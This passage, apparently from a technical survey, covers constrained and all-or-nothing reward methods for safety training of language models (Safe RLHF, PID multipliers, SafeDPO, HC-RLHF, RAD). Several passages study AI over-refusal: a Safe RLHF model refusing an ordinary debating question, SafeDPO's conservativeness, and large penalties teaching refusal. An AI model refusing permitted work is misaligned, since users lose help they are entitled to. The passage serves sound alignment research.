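The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of harm and cannot be negative. An opponent who sees the policy could then choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the average reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

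Training algorithms work in the other order, improving the policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. This leads to the same optimum if the policy can take any probabilities and if some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider Slater's condition reasonable because a model that refuses harmful questions would meet it. Under the same condition, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a bounded range of multipliers is enough if it contains an optimal one. The requirement that the policy can take any probabilities is less certain to hold for a neural network of fixed size, as it was for weighted sums.

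While λ is fixed, the term λ × d is a constant, so maximising L means maximising

average reward − λ × average cost,

which is a weighted sum. For the four answers about the locked phone, let the cost be 1 minus the safety score. The full instructions then rank first when λ is below 0.25, the detailed guide with one risky passage from 0.25 to 0.6, the safe overview from 0.6 to 5, and the hard refusal above 5. These are the same switching points as before, with λ equal to (1 − w) ÷ w.

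If the average cost is limited to 0.2, the best policy gives the safe overview 80% of the time and the detailed guide 20% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.66. The multiplier λ at this optimum is 0.6, the value at which the two answers have the same weighted sum. It also measures how much helpfulness the limit gives up, since loosening the limit by 0.1 would raise helpfulness by 0.06. A fixed weight of 0.6 would not enforce the limit, because every mixture of the two answers would have the same weighted sum, including a policy that always gives the guide and has three times the permitted cost.

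A KL penalty removes the tie, because each multiplier then has exactly one best policy. That policy's formula is the one given earlier for weighted sums, with reward − λ × cost in place of the reward. If all four answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.9 brings the average cost down to 0.2. The best policy then gives the overview 80% of the time, the guide 18%, and the full instructions and the refusal just over 1% each. A developer who had guessed a fixed weight of 0.9 would have the same optimum.

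The converse also holds. Suppose a policy maximises the weighted sum for some fixed λ, and call its average cost C. No policy with an average cost of C or less can earn more reward, because its weighted sum would then be higher. Every policy that maximises a weighted sum therefore also solves a constrained problem, where the limit is the policy's own average cost rather than a value chosen in advance.

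A constraint on the average allows some responses to be unsafe. In the phone example, one user in five still gets the guide that would help a thief. Preventing this requires a limit on the worst cases or on individual responses.

### How the multiplier moves

After each batch, the standard update is

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d),

with any negative result set to zero. Suppose that λ starts at 1, the step size is 0.5, and the average cost is first 0.4 above the limit, then 0.1 above it, then 0.2 below it. The multiplier goes to 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, then to 1.25, then to 1.15.

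By the second update, the policy had almost returned to the limit, but the multiplier was still rising. By the third, the policy was safer than required, but the multiplier was still above its starting value. The multiplier lags because it is a running total of past violations, so it peaks just as the violation ends. Its high value then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost climbs again.

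The phone example can cycle in this way forever if we leave out the KL penalty, keep the step size of 0.5, and assume that the policy switches immediately to whichever answer ranks first. At λ = 0.57 the policy gives the detailed guide, which is 0.4 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.77. The policy then switches to the safe overview, which is 0.1 under the limit, and λ falls to 0.72, 0.67, 0.62 and back to 0.57. The average cost over the five steps is 0.2, but one policy in five has a cost of 0.6, and training might stop on that one. Real policies change more gradually, which makes the jumps smaller but adds to the delay.

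Many convergence guarantees have this weakness. Du and colleagues analyse an algorithm that returns one of its successive policies at random, and their guarantee applies to that random choice. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that guarantees that hold on average are of little use for a large model, because developers cannot average its parameters across training. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy breaks the limit. In theory, this penalty has to grow as the tolerated violation shrinks, but in practice the paper uses a moderate fixed value. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multiplier and modifies the updates to guarantee that the final policy converges.

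A positive multiplier is not always large enough to reduce harm, either. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that a small training step raises a score if that score has a positive covariance with the combined reward over the policy's current responses, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. For the cost, the covariance is

Cov(cost, reward) − λ × Var(cost).

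If the four phone answers are equally likely, the two terms are 0.124 and λ × 0.162, so the cost falls only if λ is above 0.76. By the same calculation, helpfulness rises only if λ is below 0.99. A multiplier between these values improves both on the next step. The range moves as the policy changes, which is a reason to adjust λ during training.

The standard update is a form of integral control, in which the response depends on the accumulated error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, completed the PID controller by adding a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. In the worked example, a proportional term with a gain of 1 would change the multipliers from 1.2, 1.25 and 1.15 to 1.6, 1.35 and 0.95, so the penalty would be strongest when the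 violation was largest.

In most Safety Gym environments, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate or overshoot with the standard update. The proportional term damped the oscillations and reduced total violations over a wide range of step sizes. A larger step size also removed the oscillations but lowered the rewards, apparently because the penalty swung between extremes.

Other researchers have had less success. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and the standard one, even after much tuning. In its test with a simulated car, PID had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a worse 99th percentile (83 against 64). *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) recommends replacing the running total with a weighted average, because the total grows very fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy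 is unsafe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that excessive PID gains can cause oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes the standard and PID updates as special cases and is meant to reduce oscillation further. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the whole family of Lagrangian methods as very sensitive to its settings. All of this evidence comes from control tasks, so it is unclear which remedy would work best for a language model.

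The problem of reward scale should carry over. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the right multiplier is ten times larger, so the starting value and step size have to change too. A step size that works with one reward model may therefore be far too small or too large for the next. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the cost's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient.

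### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues introduced constrained optimisation to training language models from human feedback in 2023, and most later work builds on their method. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. The annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

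The cost model learned from the safe and unsafe labels as well as from the harmlessness rankings. For the labels, its training treats

σ(cost)

as the probability that a response is harmful. A cost of 0 therefore means even odds, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance of harm, and a cost of −2 means 12%. This amounts to comparing every response with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Rankings alone would leave the zero point undefined, as they do for an ordinary reward model, and a limit on cost would then have no meaning. The first cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly, and its successors in two later rounds managed about 85%. Any such mistakes carry over into what the limit permits.

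Dai and colleagues began with the constraint that every response to every prompt should have a cost of at most 0. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. With a limit of 0, two safe responses with a cost of −3 each can offset one clearly harmful response with a cost of 6.

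Their update also differs from the standard one, because it changes the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + step size × old λ × (average cost − d).

With the numbers from the worked example, the multiplier goes from 1 to 1.22, then 1.30, then 1.14. It can never reach zero, so it needs no clipping. For small steps, the change in λ is roughly proportional to λ squared, so a multiplier of 0.1 responds to a new violation about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. The estimate of the violation comes from a moving average of the costs, which adds some lag. The policy update divides (reward − λ × cost) by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause oversized steps.

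They started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters and no particular safety training. In each of three rounds they collected responses, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the prompt set. The share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the final model gained 363.86 Elo points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo formula, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

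These are large improvements on both goals, but they can't be credited to the multiplier alone. The final model had also learned from three rounds of fresh human labels and attack prompts, and Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve. The evaluation also didn't measure over-refusal separately, and one of the paper's examples suggests that this mattered. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model gave an argument about motivation and class sizes, while the final model refused and defended equal access. Dai and colleagues present the refusal as an improvement, but the question could appear in an ordinary debating exercise.

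### A learned multiplier against fixed weights

To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues repeated the first round with the reward

helpfulness score − ν × cost,

where ν was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting policy with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the policy with the learned multiplier did better than either.

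This is surprising, because the equivalence above implies that a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do as well if training reached its optimum. One possibility is that the best weight lay between those tested, since the grid has nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Another is that changing the weight during training helps. Training stops well before the optimum, and a weight that is high while the policy is unsafe and falls afterwards may produce a better policy in the same number of steps than any constant weight. This would be a real advantage, but chance could also explain the result. The experiment used one small model, one round of training and one AI judge, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

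The two set-ups also differ in their KL penalties. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the penalty's strength in proportion to the combined reward. The fixed-weight formula, as printed, lacks this division, so at a weight of 100 the KL penalty would be about 50 times weaker than in the other set-up. This may partly explain the poor results at extreme weights. At weights of 1 and 2, which matter most, the difference is small or absent.

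Dai and colleagues do not report the most informative controls, which would have been one run with ν fixed at the multiplier's final value and another with ν fixed at its average value. If both had performed worse than the adaptive run, the adaptation itself would have been responsible for the difference.

Even if a fixed weight can match the result, a learned multiplier replaces the search over weights with a single run, though the developer still has to choose a starting value, a step size and a limit. The multiplier also adjusts when conditions change, for example when a new reward model has a different scale or when the policy becomes safe enough for helpfulness to take priority. In the third round, the method mostly kept harmlessness steady and improved helpfulness.

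The limit can also be easier to interpret than a weight, depending on its units. A limit of 0 has a clear meaning for a single response. An average of −3 is harder to relate to anything a user would notice, and many different mixtures of safe and unsafe responses can produce it. A limit on the share of responses that break a rule would be clearer.

Du and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive multipliers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained policies with the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, then continued training the policy with a multiplier of 2 while adjusting the multiplier. Less than an hour of further training improved its scores considerably. However, besides the extra training, the adaptive version used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project to estimate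 how harmful the policy was, and another cost model from the same project scored the results. The improvement may therefore come as much from the extra feedback as from adjusting the multiplier.

In the same tests, the final Safe RLHF model still scored higher than every other model on the project's own test prompts. But all the new DPO policies outscored it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The scores on both sets came from Safe RLHF's first reward and cost models, which may be biased towards a policy from the same project. The results partly support Safe RLHF, since its model held up against newer methods only on familiar prompts.

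### Later experiments

The Safe RLHF group later extended the method to models that take images, in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They describe the training as "highly unstable". When performance stalled, they often could not tell whether the problem lay in the preference data, the settings or constrained optimisation itself. They added what they call a budget bound to steady the training. They report that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Those figures describe the whole system, including a new dataset, so they show that the approach can work with images but do not isolate the constraint's contribution.

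Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined learned multipliers with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They state each limit as a rate of rule-breaking, such as 1% of responses, which solves the problem of units for any rule that a program or judge can check. Their main test was a driving benchmark, on which a 3-billion-parameter model plans a car's path from images and text. The main reward covered progress and comfort. The constraints required the car to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The table gives results on the benchmark's real scenes, and higher is better in every column.

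| Training | Overall score | No collision at fault | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the car faster and less safe than it had been before reinforcement learning, while the learned multipliers made it slower and safer. Even with the multipliers, the car stayed in the drivable area only 93% of the time and avoided collisions 96% of the time, against targets of 99%. Girgis and colleagues chose the tuned weights from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning and, as in Safe RLHF, report no run with weights fixed at the values that the multipliers reached.

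Their second test used school mathematics problems, with brevity as the reward and correctness, format and whole-number answers as the constraints. They compared the method with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately but has no constraints. At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model got 88.7% of answers right and GDPO 76.8%, but the constrained model's answers were twice as long (257 tokens against 127), so the two may just be at different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and brevity. The result at 1.5 billion parameters is more persuasive because the answers were about equally long (293 and 297 tokens) and the constrained model still got more right, 71.2% against 62.9%.

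GRPO makes multipliers harder to use. In a group where only the cost varies, normalisation cancels the multiplier, as it would any weight, however often the policy breaks the limit. If the reward varies too, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and every other constraint, because GRPO divides them all by the same standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. This raised the overall score on the driving benchmark from 0.743 to 0.774.

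In October 2026, *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* qualified this advice. Normalising the combined reward preserves the ratios between the developer's chosen weights. Normalising each part separately preserves the influence of each standardised score, but the effective weights drift as the policy changes. Developers may prefer to normalise the combined reward if they care about a stated trade-off between several rewards, and to normalise each part separately if they need a multiplier to have a predictable effect.

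Learned multipliers had mixed results in the broadest comparison, in which Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics using nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Lagrangian method improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy, as did fixed weights and nearly every other method. On Qwen3-1.7B, the Lagrangian method improved all three qualities, and only fixed weights worsened one while improving the others. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. None of the rewards measured harm, so it is unclear whether these results would hold for safety.

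They also propose a controller, COVER, that could reduce the lag. A multiplier rises only after the policy has broken a limit, but COVER raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target, which can happen before the score drops. On a standard mathematics test, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with fixed weights, although accuracy still fell by about ten percentage points from its peak during training.

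## Constraints stricter than an average

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Suppose a policy gives 100 responses, 90 with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and observed it during training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. After training with Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe.

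### Testing the average on held-out data

An average measured on a sample can also be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this problem in a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit,

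where K is larger when the samples are small or the developer wants more confidence. They then run the finished policy on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

average cost + t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of responses).

The value of t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.29 for 90% confidence with 100 responses. If the bound is within the limit, the procedure returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the original model.

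The procedure provably has at most a 10% chance, or whatever limit the developer chose, of returning a policy whose average cost is too high. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test set contains. Attackers who rephrase their requests would violate the second assumption.

The guarantee still concerns an average. The 100 responses above have a standard deviation of 2.7, so the upper bound is about 0.25 and the policy fails. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound would be −0.07 and the policy would pass, even though 1,000 of the responses would be harmful. The pessimistic training constraint does discourage such a mixture because it penalises spread, but a response much safer than average adds as much to the spread as one that is more harmful than average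 by the same amount.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen2 model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. A procedure with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in about 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the theorem. However, every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the test catches bad policies. In a single comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

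These limits are hard to relate to harm because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe, and these set the zero point of its cost scale. Without such labels, a cost of 0 does not mark the border between safe and harmful responses.

### Limits on the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's costs with those of the reference policy at every rank, from the safest response to the most harmful. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs are stochastically smaller, which is a much stronger condition than a lower average. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), trains with a relaxed version:

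average over ranks of weight × max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ,

where κ is the improvement that the developer demands. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF. Because RAD uses only differences in cost, the constraint doesn't depend on where the cost model puts its zero.

The relaxed version does not count any rank at which the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference policy gives the 100 responses from the opening example, and training lowers the cost of the 90 safe ones from −1 to −3 but raises the cost of the 10 harmful ones from 8 to 20. The improvement is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the policy meets the constraint for any κ up to 1.8. RAD therefore guarantees that the weighted cost falls by at least κ only if no rank with a positive weight gets worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues expect such cost increases to approach zero as training converges.

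The weights matter more than the comparison of whole distributions. With equal weights, the guarantee covers only the average cost. If a developer instead puts all the weight on the worst tenth of responses, the weighted cost is the average cost of that tenth, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the reference policy has a CVaR of 8 and an overall average cost of −0.1. The policy that made the worst responses worse would then show no improvement and fail.

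The experiments fit this reading. On Qwen2.5-3B, over three training runs, the cost model classed 93% of responses as safe after training with Safe RLHF, 92% with equally weighted RAD and 97% with CVaR-weighted RAD. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by the reward model. Three milder weightings that also emphasised the worst responses reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

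The same cost model had supplied the training signal, so an independent check is more informative. GPT-4o-mini was used to compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests. The CVaR version won 28.6% of the comparisons, Safe RLHF won 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. One of the milder weightings did better, winning 28.0% and losing 19.9%.

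### Penalties that count only violations

Peng and colleagues begin with a stricter requirement, that every response to every prompt has a cost of at most 0. They rewrite it as

average of max(cost, 0) = 0.

A safe response now contributes exactly 0, however safe it is, so it cannot offset anything. For the 100 responses in the opening example, the average is 0.8 instead of −0.1. Training maximises

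average reward − β × KL − λ × average of max(cost, 0),

and raises λ after each batch in proportion to the remaining violations. With a step size of 0.5, the 100 responses would raise λ by 0.4, whereas the standard update would lower it by 0.05. Here λ can never fall, so it is a growing penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense.

They prove that the new problem has the same solution as the strict one if λ can grow without limit, since the penalty for any violation is then unlimited. In practice they capped λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. The penalty for a harmful response is therefore finite, and the response can still outweigh it by being sufficiently helpful.

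The implementation scores safe responses on helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones on helpfulness minus λ times their cost. This scoring might reduce over-refusal, because a policy gains no reward for making a safe answer more cautious, but Peng and colleagues did not measure this effect. The table shows their main results.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
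|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca had an average cost of −12.5, far below 0, yet more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. This is the offsetting problem in a real model. The comparison between methods does not isolate the effect of the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. The Alpaca baseline was a model that the Safe RLHF team had released, and on Llama, Peng and colleagues trained the rectified version with a learning rate two and a half times higher. GPT-4o and the cost model also judged responses to largely different prompts, so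 the gap between those two columns does not measure how often the judges disagree.

### A fixed penalty

The fixed penalty that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes in place of a moving multiplier also counts only violations, but it applies after averaging:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0).

For the 100 responses and a limit of 0, the penalty is zero, so this formula does nothing about offsetting.

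If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty of R ÷ ε keeps the average violation below ε and gives up no reward compared with the best policy that meets the limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ would have to be 100. (The theorem as printed also allows rewards down to −R, in which case the penalty needs to be twice as large.)

That is a worst-case figure, and a much smaller penalty can be enough. In the locked-phone example, with the average cost limited to 0.2, the optimal multiplier was 0.6, so any fixed penalty above 0.6 leads to the right policy. Below the limit, the policy can gain helpfulness without any penalty. Above it, the penalty for each extra unit of cost is larger than the gain in helpfulness. But the developer doesn't know the optimal multiplier in advance and may still have to search for a large enough penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* chose λ by trying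 several values.

The team also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and this range does more than the penalty to limit how far safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Ninety safe responses scoring near 0 and ten unsafe ones scoring near 1 average about 0.1, and making the ninety safer can hardly lower that average. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model won 59.5% of the time against Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. These results can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the classifier.

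All of these methods guarantee limits on the score that a learned model gives a response, not on the harm that the response does. When the team generated 1,000 responses with Safe RLHF, the original cost model classed 94 as safe, while the new classifier classed 786 as safe. So the same policy could break a limit under one model and meet it under the other. Human experts judged 72 of those 786 responses unsafe, so a policy that met the classifier's limit on every response could still do harm.

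### Constraints without a reinforcement learning loop

Some methods train directly on ranked pairs of responses, as DPO does. Du and colleagues start from the per-response limit, call it hard to solve with a neural network, and fall back on an average. For a given multiplier, the best policy satisfies

reward − λ × cost = β × ln(policy's probability ÷ reference probability) + a constant for each prompt.

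They first train a policy on helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO and use its probabilities to calculate the difference in reward between two responses. With these differences, the equation turns any candidate policy into a prediction of which response is more harmful. A second round of training adjusts the policy until its predictions match the harmfulness rankings. This requires training two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF. The guarantee applies to the average cost. It also depends on how well the ranked pairs represent the responses the policy might give, although an online version that collects new rankings removes this dependence.

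A developer can also apply the constraint when the model generates text, without changing the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) samples responses to a set of calibration prompts and uses the formula for the best policy to calculate the average cost at each λ. A higher λ never raises this cost, so a simple search finds the value that just meets the limit. The multiplier of 0.9 for the locked phone, under a KL penalty, came from the same kind of calculation. At generation time, the model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Changing the limit requires a new search but no training.

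LARA's guarantee is limited in practice. Picking the best of several samples only approximates the policy in the formula, and methods that steer the model token by token follow it even less closely. A theorem covers how many calibration samples the search needs, but for scores between −1 and 1, β of 0.1 and multipliers up to 2, its error bound includes a factor of e¹²⁰, which makes it useless at any practical sample size. In the experiments, the calibrated multiplier brought the average cost to the limit. Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, but LARA outperformed SafeDPO on helpfulness and was competitive with it on harmlessness, according to separate reward and cost models.

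Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the per-response limit in *SafeDPO*, which needs only helpfulness rankings and a safe or unsafe label for each response. They keep a pair if its preferred response is safe, reverse its ranking if only the other response is safe, and drop it if both are unsafe. They then run DPO, usually with a margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. They prove that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, though *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original objective.

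In theory, the best SafeDPO policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, which a limit on the average cannot guarantee. But this result depends on the labels and on learning the right ordering for responses outside the dataset. Training also doesn't measure how often the new policy produces unsafe responses. In a presentation of their results, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety "at the cost of conservativeness".

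### From a constraint to a conjunction

SafeDPO's derivation also shows how a strict constraint turns into a conjunctive reward. Kim and colleagues subtract the same penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response, however harmful it is. They prove that as C grows, the best policy approaches the solution of the strict problem, if the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. In the limit, an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy gives it zero probability.

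The table applies this to the four answers about the locked phone. The reward is helpfulness, minus C if the safety score is below 0.8. All four answers start equally likely, and β is 0.1.

| Penalty C | Full instructions | Guide with risky passage | Safe overview | Hard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99% | 0.7% |
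| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With a small penalty, helpfulness can still make up for a safety failure. An unlimited penalty makes safety a pass-or-fail requirement, and helpfulness then only affects the choice among safe answers. The refusal keeps a small probability because helpfulness is still a matter of degree. If a developer also makes helpfulness a pass-or-fail requirement with its own unlimited penalty, only the overview is left. In general, the best policy is then the reference policy restricted to responses that meet both requirements. An all-or-nothing reward has the same optimum in the limit as β approaches zero.

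The two rules still score failures differently during training. With a penalty for each broken requirement, a harmless refusal scores higher than an answer that is both harmful and useless, while an all-or-nothing reward gives both zero. If no response to a prompt can meet both requirements, the penalties favour responses with fewer failures.

Under GRPO, a very large safety penalty can make the update encourage a refusal almost as much as a safe, helpful answer. With C at 100 and helpfulness still a matter of degree, the four phone answers have rewards of −99, −99.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and advantages of about −1, −1, +1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation nearly erases the difference between the overview (0.6) and the refusal (0.1), whereas under the all-or-nothing rule only the overview has a positive advantage. A very large penalty may therefore teach the policy early in training to refuse.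 Helpfulness will count fully only in groups where the sampled responses are all safe or all unsafe, because the penalty then affects them all equally.

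## All-or-nothing rewards

A developer who wants responses that meet every criterion can give those responses a reward of 1 and all others 0. This is more direct than setting ever larger penalties for each unmet criterion. If a criterion is scored on a scale, it first needs a threshold, such as the 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety in the phone example.

### Joint success as the objective

The average of a number that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The average all-or-nothing reward is therefore the joint success rate, the probability that a sampled response meets all the criteria at once. A weighted sum of the same pass-or-fail results averages

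w × P(helpful) + (1 − w) × P(safe),

which depends on how often the policy is helpful and how often it is safe, but not on whether it is both in the same response.

Two policies can have the same average scores but different joint success rates. Suppose one policy gives helpful but harmful answers half the time and refuses the other half. A second policy gives helpful and safe answers half the time and unhelpful and harmful ones the other half, such as muddled instructions that could still hurt someone. Both average 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, so their weighted sums are equal whatever the weights, and a limit on average harm doesn't separate them either. But the first policy's joint success rate is 0, because none of its answers are both helpful and safe, while the second's is 0.5.

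For two criteria, the joint success rate is

P(helpful) + P(safe) − 1 + P(neither).

The averages therefore leave out only the probability that a response fails both criteria. In the example, this probability is 0 for one policy and 0.5 for the other. In practice it may often be small, because a refusal is usually safe and a harmful answer usually gives the user what they asked for. If no response fails both criteria, equal weights give a reward of 1 to full successes and 0.5 to everything else, whereas the all-or-nothing rule gives 1 and 0. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference in scale, so the advantages are exactly the same under both.

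The two rules differ when the weights are unequal, when the scores are graded, or when there are more than two criteria. With an eight-item rubric, for instance, the fraction of items met is higher for a response that misses one item than for a response that misses five, but the all-or-nothing reward is the same for both.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to rewards of 0 or 1. The reference probability of every passing response gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and that of every failing response gets a factor of 1, so

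odds of joint success = odds under the reference × exp(1/β),

where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

With β at 0.1, the odds of joint success rise by a factor of about 22,000. A policy that starts with a joint success rate of 1% would end at 99.6%, and one that starts at 0.01% would end at 69%. With β at 1, the factor is only 2.7, and 1% would become 2.7%. A developer can also choose β to reach a target success rate. Going from 20% to 95% multiplies the odds by 76, which requires a β of 1 ÷ ln 76, or about 0.23.

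If the four phone answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, an equally weighted sum leaves 23% of the probability on the guide with the risky passage and 5% on the full instructions. The all-or-nothing reward leaves less than 0.01% on each. Much of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards, because the overview scores 0.1 higher than the guide under the weighted sum and 1 higher under the all-or-nothing reward. Cutting β to 0.01 would make the weighted sum reduce the guide's probability relative to the overview just as much.

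GRPO changes the exponent. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that dividing by the standard deviation replaces 1/β with

1 ÷ (β × √(p(1 − p))),

where p is the success rate of the previous policy on that prompt (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The exponent is smallest, at 2/β, when the policy succeeds half the time, and rises to about 10/β when it succeeds 1% of the time. The same β is therefore a much weaker brake on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes. Mroueh proves that the success rate settles above its starting value, assuming that the policy can take any probabilities and that each step reaches its optimum.

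Without a KL penalty, a policy that gives the same passing answer every time earns as much as one that varies its answers. A small penalty should favour variety, since the best policy keeps the passing responses in their original proportions. But a real model may be unable to match those proportions exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then favours a narrow policy. In one toy example, one policy passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions, while another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second scores higher if the penalty is small enough.

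### WaltzRL

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an all-or-nothing reward for safety. A response earned a reward of 1 only if it was neither unsafe nor an over-refusal. WildGuard, a safety classifier, evaluated the responses, and the source of each prompt determined whether a refusal counted as an over-refusal.

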